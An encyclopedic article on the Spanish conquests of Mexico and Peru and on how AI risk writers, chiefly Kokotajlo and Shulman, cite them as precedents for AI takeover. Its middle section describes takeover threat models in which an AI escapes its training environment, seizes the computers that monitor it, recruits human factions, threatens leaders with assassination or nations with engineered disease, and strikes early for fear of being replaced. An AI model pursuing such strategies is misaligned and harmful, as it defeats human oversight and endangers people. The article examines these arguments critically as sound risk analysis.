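# The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as precedents for AI takeover

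## The two conquests in outline

In the sixteenth century, private Spanish companies fighting beside Indigenous armies brought the two largest states in the Americas, the Aztec and Inca empires, under the Spanish Crown. Hernán Cortés's company landed in Mexico in 1519 and, with its allies, took the Aztec capital in August 1521. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's company seized the Inca ruler in November 1532 and entered the Inca capital a year later, though an independent Inca court held out in the mountains until 1572. Neither company began with more than a few hundred Spaniards, so some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the two wars as evidence that a small force can take control of a society many times its size. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on who fought and in what numbers.

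### Two empires

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, in the highland basin around modern Mexico City. From about 1430 they drew tribute from a growing number of defeated neighbors. Tenochtitlan, the strongest of the three, stood on an island in a lake, with causeways to the shore, and historians call its people the Mexica. The empire's subjects lived in several hundred city-states, called altepeme (singular altepetl) in Nahuatl, the region's main language. Each had its own ruler, lands and identity, and most kept all three after defeat. They owed the alliance cloth, food, cacao, feathers and other goods on a fixed schedule, but otherwise largely governed themselves. In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist Carballo calls this indirect control, in which a dominant city sought supremacy and taxes but did not try to manage its subjects' politics,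 religion or economy. Tlaxcala, a confederation east of Tenochtitlan, had resisted the empire for decades and was still unconquered when the Spaniards arrived.

The Incas called their empire Tawantinsuyu, roughly "the four parts together". It stretched along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile, and its government was much more involved in its subjects' daily lives than the Aztec government was. The Sapa Inca, the sole ruler, governed from Cuzco through provincial governors and, below them, local lords. Officials grouped the households under these lords in tens, hundreds and thousands. Households owed the state labor more than goods. Under the mit'a, a rotating labor service, they farmed state land, built roads, carried loads and fought. The state also moved whole communities from one province to another as colonists.

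Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, described this system in operation (*Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, trans. Markham, 1970). In October 1532 a Spanish detachment reached two highland towns and found a walled building full of women weaving cloth for the Inca army, and two houses stocked with shoes, cakes of salt and other supplies for the troops. The road through the towns ran more than 300 leagues from Cuzco to Quito, and its mountain stretch was wide enough for six horsemen to ride abreast. A lodging house stood at the end of each day's journey. At one bridge a guard collected dues from everyone who crossed with a load.

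Nobody knows how many people either empire ruled. Estimates for central Mexico in 1519, which include peoples outside the empire, run from about 5 to 25 million. Most estimates for the Inca Empire fall between 6 and 14 million, though some are far higher. The ranges are wide because scholars mostly work backwards from colonial counts made after epidemics had killed much of the population. Even the lowest figure for central Mexico amounts to about ten thousand inhabitants for every Spaniard who landed with Cortés.

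### The conquistador company

Neither Cortés nor Pizarro commanded a royal army. Conquistadors belonged to private armed companies licensed to explore and conquer, and they lived on their shares of the spoils. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books on the subject, credits the historian Matthew Restall with the point that these men were free agents, though later accounts described them as soldiers of the king.

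The clearest example of how such a company worked comes from Peru. *The Pizarro Family Enterprise in Sixteenth-Century Peru* (Varon 1994) traces the company's money through the archives. In the first years of Spanish activity in the Caribbean, a few investors hired men for wages. By the 1520s, each man instead brought his own weapons and equipment and took an agreed share of whatever the company won. Only the sailors still received wages. The members called one another *compañeros* and avoided the word "soldier" because it implied a wage.

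Men who contributed more, such as a horse, received a larger share of the plunder. When the company divided the Inca ruler's ransom, a horseman named Diego Maldonado received 7,770 gold pesos and 362 marks of silver, while Gonzalo Maldonado, who fought on foot, received 4,440 pesos and 181 marks. People who did not join the expedition could also invest. Diego de Porras, the company's agent in Panama, sent a mare to the war with a partner in return for half of what she earned. He later complained to the Crown that the mare and her share of the plunder were together worth 4,600 pesos and that his partner had paid him only 1,000.

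The expedition also relied on larger investments. Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro were by then among the richest men in Panama, with mines, farmland and Indigenous laborers, and they put their joint estate into the venture. Gaspar de Espinosa, a judge and merchant whose family ran a bank in Seville, provided more money in the last stage. Merchants followed the expedition and sold horses, weapons and food on credit, to be repaid with gold the expedition had not yet seized.

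The Crown gave permission for conquests but, according to World History Encyclopedia, left the cost and danger to the adventurers and took a percentage of the gains. In Peru, Pizarro set aside a fifth for the king. The Crown issued his license at Toledo in July 1529, making him governor for life over 200 leagues of coast. The license also protected him against other Spaniards. When the governor of Nicaragua prepared to send his own men south, Varon notes, the queen forbade it without Pizarro's consent. Cortés had no comparable document. He sailed for Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, whose instructions covered exploration and trade. Once ashore, Cortés threw off Velázquez's authority, founded a town and bargained directly with the Crown after the fact.

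The members hoped for plunder and, as a lasting reward, an encomienda, which was a Crown grant of the tribute and labor of a named Indigenous community. Men who obtained a good one tended to settle, while the rest joined the next entrada, an armed expedition into territory Spaniards did not rule. Governors and wealthy settlers helped pay for these expeditions, partly as an investment and partly, according to Varon, to get rid of the men who went. Both conquests therefore drew on older colonies. Cuba and the other Caribbean islands sent ships, horses and recruits to Mexico, and Panama and Nicaragua sent them to Peru.

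### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés left Cuba in February 1519 with eleven ships, about 500 soldiers, perhaps 100 sailors and 16 horses. He fought a battle on the coast of Tabasco in March and landed near what is now Veracruz in April. He founded a town and disabled his ships, then marched inland in August with 300 to 400 Spaniards, leaving the others on the coast.

Early in September Cortés entered Tlaxcala. Carballo recounts that the Otomi people of the northern frontier fought him first, then the main Tlaxcalan forces, before the Tlaxcalans chose to ally with him. In October the Spaniards and their allies killed a great many people at Cholula, a city on the way to the capital. On 8 November 1519 they entered Tenochtitlan, where the ruler, Moctezuma, received them as guests. Within about a week they were holding him captive.

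Velázquez, who had not forgiven the breach, sent a fleet under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. It reached the coast in the spring of 1520 with about 900 men by a common count, some 80 of them mounted, though other estimates are higher. Cortés left roughly 100 Spaniards in Tenochtitlan under Pedro de Alvarado, hurried to the coast and attacked Narváez's camp at Cempoala on the night of 27 May with fewer than 300 Spaniards and some Indigenous allies. He captured Narváez with few losses. Most of Narváez's men then joined Cortés, giving him the largest single reinforcement he ever received.

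While Cortés was away, Alvarado's men had massacred Mexica nobles at a religious festival, and the city had risen against them. Cortés returned on 24 June with more than 1,000 Spaniards and was besieged in his quarters. Moctezuma died within days; Spanish and Indigenous accounts disagree about who killed him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and their Tlaxcalan allies tried to slip out along a causeway, but the Mexica caught them on it. Cortés admitted to 150 Spanish dead, but most later estimates are several times that, up to about 1,200. A week later the survivors fought their way past another army at Otumba. Roughly 500 Spaniards reached Tlaxcala, most of them wounded.

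Cortés took most of a year to rebuild his force. Ships kept arriving at Veracruz. Some brought supplies for Narváez, whom Velázquez believed to be in command, some came from a failed colony further up the coast, and some belonged to merchants. Together they added several hundred men. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. At the end of December Cortés mustered about 590 Spaniards and set out again for the lake with a large Tlaxcalan force. Another convoy brought around 200 more men and at least 60 horses early in 1521. By late April he had some 900 Spaniards, including 86 horsemen and 118 crossbowmen and arquebusiers (men with early handguns). He also had thirteen brigantines, small sailing vessels built for the lake.

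The siege began in late May 1521. Indigenous allies made up the great majority of the besieging army; estimates of their number start at about 50,000. On 30 June the Mexica routed an attacking force and captured at least 40 Spaniards, whom they later killed. On 13 August the Spaniards captured Cuauhtémoc, the last independent Mexica ruler, and the fighting in the city stopped.

According to Carballo, the story that "a mere 500 Spaniards" toppled the Aztec empire is a myth because it leaves out tens of thousands of Indigenous fighters. It also leaves out most of the Spaniards, who numbered roughly 2,000 including the landing party, Narváez's men and later arrivals.

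### Peru, 1532–1572

Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire on his third voyage down the Pacific coast. He first left Panama in November 1524 with 112 Spaniards, many of whom died of hunger on an empty coast. On his second voyage, after long delays, he found the Inca port of Tumbes and brought back enough gold, silver and fine cloth to interest the Spanish court. According to Xerez's account in Markham, he sailed again in January 1531 with 180 men and 37 horses in three ships.

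Pizarro landed well north of Tumbes and spent more than a year working his way down the coast of modern Ecuador, where reinforcements joined him. Two of his ships returned from Panama with 26 horsemen and 30 foot soldiers. Varon adds two independent parties from Nicaragua that had their own hopes in the south. Sebastián de Benalcázar brought 30 men, and Hernando de Soto arrived with about 100 around Christmas 1531, while the company was fighting the people of Puná, an island in the Gulf of Guayaquil. Together, the reinforcements roughly equaled the original force from Panama.

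The Spaniards crossed to Tumbes in the spring of 1532, left it on 16 May, and founded San Miguel, their first town in Peru, a little further south. On 24 September Pizarro set out from there to find Atahualpa, who had just defeated his half-brother Huascar in a civil war for the throne. A few days into the march he counted 67 horsemen and 110 men on foot, and announced that anyone who preferred to go back and settle could do so. Nine men went back, which left 168, the number *The Men of Cajamarca* (University of Texas Press, 1972) gives in its collective biography of the company. Xerez's totals after the nine had gone, 62 horse and 102 foot, are four short of that, probably because of a slip. About 65 more Spaniards stayed behind at San Miguel.

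The company entered the highland town of Cajamarca on 15 November 1532. The next day it seized Atahualpa and killed a large part of his retinue. He offered a ransom in gold and silver, and Almagro arrived with about 150 more men while Atahualpa's subjects were still bringing it in. The Spaniards began melting down the treasure in May 1533 and executed Atahualpa in July. About 300 of them then marched on Cuzco with growing numbers of Andean allies. They fought Atahualpa's generals on the way and entered the city in mid-November. Pizarro recognized Manco Inca, a half-brother of both Atahualpa and Huascar, as Sapa Inca.

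News of the ransom drew other Spaniards. In 1534 Alvarado, by now governor of Guatemala, crossed the Ecuadorian Andes with around 500 Spaniards, hoping to take Quito for himself. Dyck, reviewing a recent history of the expedition, describes a disastrous passage through the snow, after which Alvarado discovered that Almagro had got there first. Almagro coaxed away some of Alvarado's men and then, Varon reports, bought the rest of the expedition, including its ships, for 100,000 pesos. Most of the men stayed in Peru. Pizarro founded Lima in January 1535, and later that year Almagro led several hundred Spaniards south to Chile.

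In May 1536 Manco turned on the Spaniards and besieged Cuzco, where fewer than 200 of them held out alongside Indigenous allies. His commanders destroyed several relief columns in the mountains and attacked Lima. Pizarro appealed for help to Spanish colonies as far away as Mexico. Espinosa, the financier, came from Panama with 200 men he had recruited for a different conquest. He landed after the Spaniards had checked the rising on the coast. A Spanish attack on Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo failed in January 1537. The siege ended that spring, when Almagro returned from Chile, and Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains northwest of Cuzco.

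The victors then fought one another. In April 1538 Pizarro's brother Hernando defeated Almagro outside Cuzco and later executed him, and in 1541 Almagro's followers murdered Francisco Pizarro in Lima. Manco ruled in Vilcabamba until 1544, when Spanish fugitives he had sheltered killed him. Three of his sons ruled after him, at times negotiating with the colonial government. According to Dyck, R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest treats Vilcabamba as a base of continuing resistance rather than a court in exile. On that reading, the war in Peru lasted four decades and ended in 1572, when the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent some 250 Spaniards and a larger Indigenous force into the mountains. They captured Túpac Amaru, the last Sapa Inca, who was beheaded in the main square of Cuzco on 24 September.

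## How AI risk writers argue from the conquests

AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human societies against the will of the people in them. A common reason for doubting that this could happen is the belief that a single actor would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. On this view, the actor would have to begin with the resources of a major state, such as China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI that rapidly improved its own abilities might grow that fast, but such progress would probably spread across many companies and countries, so no one system would get far enough ahead.

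Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) offers the conquests as counterexamples to a view he privately called "the China argument". In one form of the argument, an AI that seized North Korea and used it as a base would lose, because the United States and China would crush it. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The summary of the opposing view is his own, but he said he had heard versions of it from Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts and commented on his draft, and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

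### Kokotajlo's four conditions

Kokotajlo, who warned readers that he was not a historian, worked only from Wikipedia articles. He added a third example to Cortés and Pizarro: Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. He is a weaker example of takeover because he wanted ports rather than whole empires, but Kokotajlo used his case to argue that the pattern did not depend on conditions peculiar to the Americas.

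The post avoids the myth that 500 Spaniards fought alone. It gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies for the final assault on Tenochtitlan. But it wrongly dates the alliance with Tlaxcala to after the Spaniards fled the capital in the summer of 1520, when the alliance was already about ten months old. It also describes the Tlaxcalans as thinking about rebellion, though Tlaxcala had never belonged to the empire. The dating error matters because Cortés was already allied with a regional power when he first entered Tenochtitlan.

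From the three cases Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite four handicaps.

An AI attempting a takeover may hold only a tiny share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo estimated that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and Spain committed very little of its strength to the war. Kokotajlo also thought the expedition had no way to resupply, but the ships that reached Veracruz in 1520 and 1521 contradict this. Because the conquerors relied so heavily on diplomacy, he suggested picturing an AI takeover as a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them. In this scenario, the side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers rule in practice, using the people who obey them to put down those who do not.

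Kokotajlo argued that an AI might take over even if its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning were "not that much better" than its opponents'. Steel armor, horses and gunpowder were new to the Americas, but armored men still died and gunpowder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have taken Mexico, and guessed that the Spaniards succeeded because they also had experience from earlier conquests. Better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defenses, breaking into computers and writing propaganda might therefore be enough for an AI, without exotic inventions such as self-replicating nanobots. In a world full of AI systems, most of them under human control, one that was only somewhat better than the rest might still take over.

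An AI may also start with very little information. Cortés had heard rumors of a rich empire and learned the rest on the way. Kokotajlo imagined an AI that hacked its way out of its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its makers. He argued that it might still be dangerous if it learned and reasoned well.

Finally, the conquering force may be disunited. Cortés had to defeat Narváez, and the Pizarros fought Almagro before they had secured Peru. Kokotajlo asked why no local ruler had exploited these quarrels and prevailed. His answer was partly cunning but "mostly other things", and he presumed that the Spaniards had been united in the ways that mattered. This presumption adds little to the fact that they won. He nonetheless expected that AI systems could also compete fiercely with one another while conquering the world.

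Kokotajlo's post concluded cautiously that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favorable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. In later comments he went further, saying he was by then fairly convinced that an AI could take over the world even if it surpassed the ablest humans by no more than they surpass ordinary people. He also saw a parallel in the conquistadors' bluffing. All three claimed to speak for a powerful state that would soon send more men, though the men on their way to Cortés had orders to arrest him. An AI could tell people that every later AI would give them the same advice, so they might as well come to terms with the first. Kokotajlo admitted a nagging worry that the conquistadors had simply been lucky, though he did not find this plausible.

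His second condition is ambiguous, which affects the whole argument. When a reader objected that obsidian shattered against Spanish steel, Kokotajlo conceded that the Spaniards' technology was far better, judged by results. He had meant that it looked only slightly better on paper, since both sides fielded masses of men on foot with shields and the Spaniards added some horses and cannon. He argued that an observer in 1519 would have underrated that difference, and that people today would make the same mistake about an army with somewhat better drones and rockets. This claim is easier to defend than the original, but it is a different one. If the advantage was large and merely looked small, the conquests are evidence that people misjudge military advantages, not that a small advantage is enough.

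### The predictions and the withdrawn caveat

The post drew so much attention that Kokotajlo decided to read further. He chose William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests, in a volume of 1,400 pages. Before he read them he published a list of predictions, most with a stated confidence, to stop himself from bending the facts to fit what he already believed. Afterwards he graded them. The main ones were these:

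| Prediction | Confidence | His grade after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though Prescott gives no totals |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| The text would show disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
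| Cortés knew more than Aztec leaders about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but by less than he expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armor mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No; horses came first |
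| In Peru, disease mattered mostly by reducing numbers and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro designed his strategy around Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | Yes; they knew nothing |

Kokotajlo committed to his predictions in advance, which is good practice and rare among people who argue from history. But the exercise tested less than it appears to, because many of the predictions were loosely worded, he was the only judge, and he checked them mostly against one old narrative, Prescott's. The title of Dyck's review, which refers to the "ghosts of Prescott", suggests how some specialists now regard that narrative. When a reader recommended recent revisionist histories, Kokotajlo replied that they seemed more tendentious than Prescott, though he meant to look at them. The result of the most direct test of his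 theory about cunning, at least for Mexico, was "unclear".

The most important grade concerns Cortés's chances without smallpox. Kokotajlo argued that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. He also argued that the uprising that drove Cortés out, which followed a massacre by Cortés's own men, might never have happened or might have failed. This argument depends on Cortés having governed the empire through the captive Moctezuma, a claim that comes largely from the conquistadors' own accounts.

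Disease was the main objection to Kokotajlo's post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, from the start. In response to Matthew Barnett and other readers, he added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, which meant that an AI would need a crisis as well as an advantage. After reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct. The post's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where it also appeared, shows neither edit. In a later review, he endorsed the post again and called the criticism about disease pretty wrong. He thought the post had mattered because many people he respected believed an AI would need godlike powers to take over, and the conquistadors were his favorite counterexample.

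His own grades do not fully support the withdrawal. He was not sure that Cortés would have had even a 50% chance of winning without smallpox, so the disease may well have decided the war, even if Cortés could conceivably have won without it. He predicted that Pizarro would have done as well if Peru had had a smaller population and no epidemic, but still a bloody civil war. A civil war is the kind of disruption that the caveat described.

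### Gathering allies and striking early

In the June 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future of AI, about how an AI takeover might work. Shulman credited the conquistador analogy to an OpenAI employee, almost certainly Kokotajlo, but his emphasis was different.

In his version, better weapons let the Spaniards win local battles, but they were so few that they would have died in a direct fight against everyone. They survived because they became a Schelling point, which in game theory is an option people converge on without prior agreement. Each group that resented the Aztec Empire could expect others to join the Spaniards, which made joining safer. These allies did most of the fighting and gradually lost their independence afterwards.

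Shulman imagined AI systems in the conquistadors' role, but with more leverage. They could threaten whole countries with engineered diseases or individual leaders with assassination, and they could offer advanced technology to states that had fallen behind. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept the offer. Shulman answered that a government that refused would have to worry that another would accept. Human factions, each trying to secure its own position, could then do much of the work of subjugating humanity. Patel added that the East India Company had expanded by allying with one Indian kingdom against another. Shulman also thought that an AI might need fewer allies than Cortés did, because it could make each of them so much more powerful. As an example, he cited the initial invasions of the Iraq wars, in which he estimated that better-aimed weapons helped American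 forces inflict about a hundred losses for each one they suffered.

Shulman spoke of "major advantages" in technology, whereas Kokotajlo had written of modest ones. In Shulman's scenario, before any bargaining begins, the AI systems have already taken control of the computers that run and monitor them, and their scientific abilities far exceed those of people. The conquests therefore support only one step, the recruitment of human allies, and he claimed only that the precedent makes this step more plausible. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, but he attributed those odds to the speed of AI progress and the short time it would leave for making AI safe. He also thought AI conspirators would in one respect have a harder task than any human rebels, because training constantly pushes an AI to produce whatever its human evaluators rate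 most highly, and they would give high ratings to evidence of a plot.

Shulman mentioned that some AI systems might act early because they feared that a newer generation would replace them. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, develops this idea. Cortés had reason to hurry, because Velázquez could send a larger force after him. An AI that expects stronger competitors has a similar reason to strike before it is ready, and humans might defeat a premature strike. The essay explicitly assumes that attempts to align AI with human interests have failed and that no AI system can make a sudden, overwhelming leap in ability. It also assumes that several AI systems with different interests are competing and that some of them foresee falling behind, since an AI without rivals could wait.

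This essay treats rivalry among the conquerors as an opportunity for the defenders, whereas Kokotajlo saw it as no obstacle to conquest. The war in Mexico only partly supports the essay's more hopeful view. Narváez's expedition nearly ruined Cortés but also reinforced him, and he took Tenochtitlan little more than a year after the Mexica had driven him out. Defeating a first strike would protect people only if the attacker could not recover and try again.

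*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* justifies using Cortés partly on the grounds that many people know the story, and it calls the Aztecs technologically and strategically inferior. Familiarity makes an example useful for explaining an idea but does not make it better evidence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, draws on a wider range of cases. It pairs thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong with concrete precedents, in answer to people who dismiss such worries as fearmongering. One reader planned to cite it whenever someone asked how an AI could take over.

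### The argument in numbered premises

Stated as a series of premises, the argument from the conquests runs as follows:

1. Small Spanish companies gained lasting control of the Aztec and Inca empires, whose populations were thousands of times larger than the companies.
2. The companies began with few resources, little knowledge of their targets and serious quarrels among themselves.
3. Their advantages in technology and political skill were modest. They turned those advantages into control by recruiting local factions, which they later subjugated.
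4. They could have won without epidemics, civil wars or exceptional luck.
5. An AI could have advantages over people at least as great as those the Spaniards had over their opponents, and it would find human societies at least as divided.
6. No difference between the two situations would prevent an AI from turning its advantages into control in the same way.
7. Therefore an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined in order to take over.

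The first four premises are about history, and the next two are about AI. Kokotajlo's caveat about chaos and disruption amounted to giving up premise 4, which would have limited the conclusion to troubled times. Shulman's version drops the word "modest" from premise 3. That makes the history easier to defend, but an AI would then need a larger advantage for the precedent to apply.

On a weak reading, the conclusion is only that such a takeover is possible. One sound example is enough to refute the rule that a conqueror must always start with more power than everyone else. The siege of Tenochtitlan is not a straightforward example, because the Spaniards were a small minority of the besieging army, and someone who believes in the balance of power can reply that the stronger side won. The case would then show that a newcomer can gather the necessary power from other people instead of starting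 with it. To establish even that, historians would need to show who directed the coalition, what its members wanted and how the Spaniards came to rule them. The weak reading also depends on premise 6, since a strategy that worked for armed men in the 1520s might be impossible for software.

On a strong reading, an AI with modest advantages would be likely to succeed. Two famous victories are not enough to support that claim, which requires a list of comparable expeditions, including failures, and the share that ended in lasting control. Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases and later guessed that there had been one or two comparable failures for every success, but he had not compiled such a list. The two victories are also not independent, because Pizarro learned from Cortés. The strong reading further requires evidence that the Spaniards won through advantages an AI would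 share, and not through circumstances such as smallpox. Kokotajlo estimated Cortés's chances without the disease at somewhere above 10% and possibly above 50%. That is high enough for the weak reading, but the lower end of the range would not support the strong one, because it means Cortés would probably have lost without smallpox.

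## Who told the story, and how historians have revised it

Spaniards seeking rewards or, in a few cases, pardons from the Crown wrote most of the early accounts of the conquests. Their claims looked stronger if a small band of Spaniards had overcome a huge enemy, and they gained nothing by sharing the credit. William Prescott, whose histories Kokotajlo used to check his argument, worked mainly from these accounts. Since the 1990s, specialists have used Indigenous sources to challenge the Spanish accounts, although many of those sources also came from people pursuing claims.

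### Letters, petitions and memoirs

The historian Camilla Townsend writes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Cortés's letters to King Charles are the only documents undoubtedly written by a participant during the war in Mexico. The letters were also a legal defense. The novelist Álvaro Enrigue recounts in The New York Review of Books that Velázquez withdrew Cortés's commission before the fleet left Cuba and later tried to brand him a traitor. Cortés therefore had to persuade the king that his disobedience had served the Crown. In his second letter, he reported that Moctezuma had accepted Charles as his lord in November 1519, almost a year earlier. If that was true, the Mexica who drove the Spaniards out in 1520 were rebels, and Cortés could lawfully make war on them.

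The letters also made a good story, which writers have repeated for five centuries. Huber and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, compare its plot to that of many modern novels and films: the hero enters a foreign land for a noble cause, comes close to disaster and defeats an overwhelming enemy.

Lesser conquistadors sought rewards from the Crown through probanzas, sworn statements of their services. A petitioner had to prove what he himself had done, usually through witnesses who had served with him. Mentioning the thousands of Indigenous fighters did not help him prove this and could make his own part look small. Not Even Past, a history site, describes two petitioners of very different social rank who stressed their service to the Crown and got what they wanted, one a royal pension and the other Indigenous tribute.

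The two most widely read early histories were also written by interested parties. Francisco López de Gómara, who published his in 1552, had been Cortés's chaplain and secretary in Spain and had never seen the Americas. He made Cortés the center of the story. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a veteran of the war who held land in Guatemala, wrote his *True History* partly in reply. He wanted recognition for ordinary conquistadors like himself, so he spread the credit among more Spaniards. His book was published in 1632, long after his death.

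The record for Peru is thinner. According to Covey's history of the conquest, as Dyck summarizes it, few contemporaries described the last days of Inca rule, and Spaniards who had not taken part wrote most of the printed accounts. Xerez is an exception, but as Pizarro's secretary at Cajamarca he was hardly impartial.

The conquest of Guatemala shows how Indigenous fighters disappeared from such accounts. Pedro de Alvarado invaded the Maya highlands in 1524, and later writers often called him "the conqueror of Guatemala". In two letters to Cortés, he described the fighting almost entirely as the work of his own company. He mentioned only in an aside that about 250 Spaniards had 5,000 or 6,000 Indigenous allies with them.

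Recent research reviewed by Dyck gives the allies a much larger part. Tlaxcalans and other Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl) far outnumbered the Spaniards in the invading forces. Alvarado spent only about six and a half years in the region between 1523 and 1541, and his brother Jorge brought more of it under Spanish control. In 1585 Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian from Tlaxcala, wrote an account of his province that contains 156 pictures. The scenes of fighting in Guatemala and El Salvador show a single Spaniard on horseback among larger numbers of Indigenous warriors on both sides.

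### Prescott, Diamond and their critics

Prescott, a Bostonian, published his history of the conquest of Mexico in 1843 and its companion on Peru in 1847. Both sold well on two continents. According to *Narrando a Conquista* (Kalil and Fernandes, 2019), a survey of historical writing on the Mexican war, the first book opens with a "philosophical" part on Indigenous society, which Prescott treated as a set of customs without a history. It then narrates the war and ends with a life of Cortés. Prescott took much of this emphasis on Cortés from the Spanish author Antonio de Solís, whose 1684 account followed the sixteenth-century chroniclers. Prescott explained the victory of a handful of men by the superiority of their civilization, which he thought was bound to prevail.

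Mexican readers objected to Prescott's account almost immediately. José Fernando Ramírez, who wrote a commentary for one of the two Mexican translations, rejected its picture of the Aztecs as barbarians. When Prescott called Nahuatl unmusical, Ramírez replied that an ear accustomed to "Yankee Doodle" could hardly judge. Other critics complained that Prescott had made little use of Indigenous documents. But nationalist writers in Mexico mostly reversed his heroes and villains, celebrating Cuauhtémoc and condemning Cortés. Their story of Mexico against Spain could not easily include the Tlaxcalans. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the essay collection *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), its editors argue that scholars with opposing politics played down Indigenous forces for different reasons.

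Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) rejected Prescott's belief in superior peoples but tried to solve the same puzzle. Diamond, a biologist, asked why Atahualpa had not captured the king of Spain. The immediate causes he identified included steel weapons, horses, ships, writing and disease, but he traced these advantages to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and crops spread easily along its east–west axis, where conditions changed little. In Mexico, farmers needed millennia to turn teosinte, a wild grass with tiny bunches of seeds, into something like modern maize. Full-time farming therefore began later there, which delayed the growth in population and technology that followed.

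Kalil and Fernandes object that Diamond, like Prescott, made Indigenous defeat look inevitable, and they identify Prescott as Diamond's main source. For the capture of Atahualpa, Diamond combined the testimony of Pizarro's companions, who had good reason to stress how few they were. According to Dyck's summary, Covey thinks that contrasting a few Spaniards with tens of thousands of Inca troops preserves nineteenth-century values, even among readers who reject that century's racism. He gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, which suggests that a technological lead could shrink during a war.

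Townsend takes Diamond's side. She argues that historians avoid admitting that the Spaniards had better technology because they fear it would imply greater intelligence, and that Diamond showed it need not. She dismisses as unbelievable the suggestion that, with better luck, the Aztecs might have modernized as Japan did in the nineteenth century. She puts technology "front and center" in her own account, and counts printing presses and navigation instruments as well as weapons. So not all specialists regard technology as a minor cause. But Diamond's geography best explains outcomes over centuries. Every Spanish expedition had the advantages of the same continent, so geography cannot explain why one succeeded and another failed.

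### Nahua accounts and their biases

No Nahua account of the war survives from the 1520s or 1530s. Huber and Schwaller stress that Indigenous authors wrote all their surviving texts under colonial rule, most of them decades after the events.

The fullest Nahua account of the conquest is Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Nahua life that the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants. In the 1550s his students interviewed elderly people who had lived under the old order. The historian James Lockhart noticed that Book Twelve reads like two documents. The first part, which runs from the sighting of Spanish ships to the festival massacre, is full of omens, and much of the later myth that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods comes from it. The second part describes the fighting almost as a military archivist would.

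Townsend persuasively explains the difference. The old men had probably fought in the war as youths, but they had never attended Moctezuma's councils, and his closest advisers had died in the conquest. Sahagún's assistants also came from the noble and priestly families whom other Nahuas might blame for failing to foresee the invasion. A story in which their elders had read the signs correctly protected these families' reputation. Book Twelve is therefore much better evidence for the street fighting of 1520 and 1521 than for Moctezuma's state of mind.

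Tlaxcalan sources have a different bias. The Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a large mid-sixteenth-century painted cloth that survives only in later copies, shows Tlaxcalan warriors beside the Spaniards in battle after battle. Its painters left out the fighting between Tlaxcala and Cortés before the alliance. Tlaxcala's leaders wanted privileges from the Crown and presented their city as a loyal partner from the beginning.

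Such claims could grow with time. Huber and Schwaller's volume describes Don Zacarías de Santiago, a noble who traveled to Spain with a Tlaxcalan delegation in 1584 and obtained a coat of arms. Late colonial documents cast him as a conquistador who had greeted Cortés in 1519, which was impossible. Several communities remembered him this way partly because it served their interests at the time.

Historians therefore cannot simply replace a Spanish version with an Indigenous one. The most reliable evidence is often a statement that did not benefit its author. Alvarado mentioned his thousands of allies only in passing and had nothing to gain by it, so his remark is more convincing than a Tlaxcalan painting of them.

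### The New Conquest History

The Mexican scholar Miguel León-Portilla brought Nahua accounts to a wide public in 1959 with *Visión de los vencidos*, published in English as *The Broken Spears*. He presented the conquest as the violent destruction of a world. Kalil and Fernandes note that he counted even the Tlaxcalans among the vanquished because they lost their old culture. From the 1970s Lockhart and his students turned to more ordinary Nahuatl documents, such as wills, land sales and council minutes. These showed that local communities kept much of their old organization.

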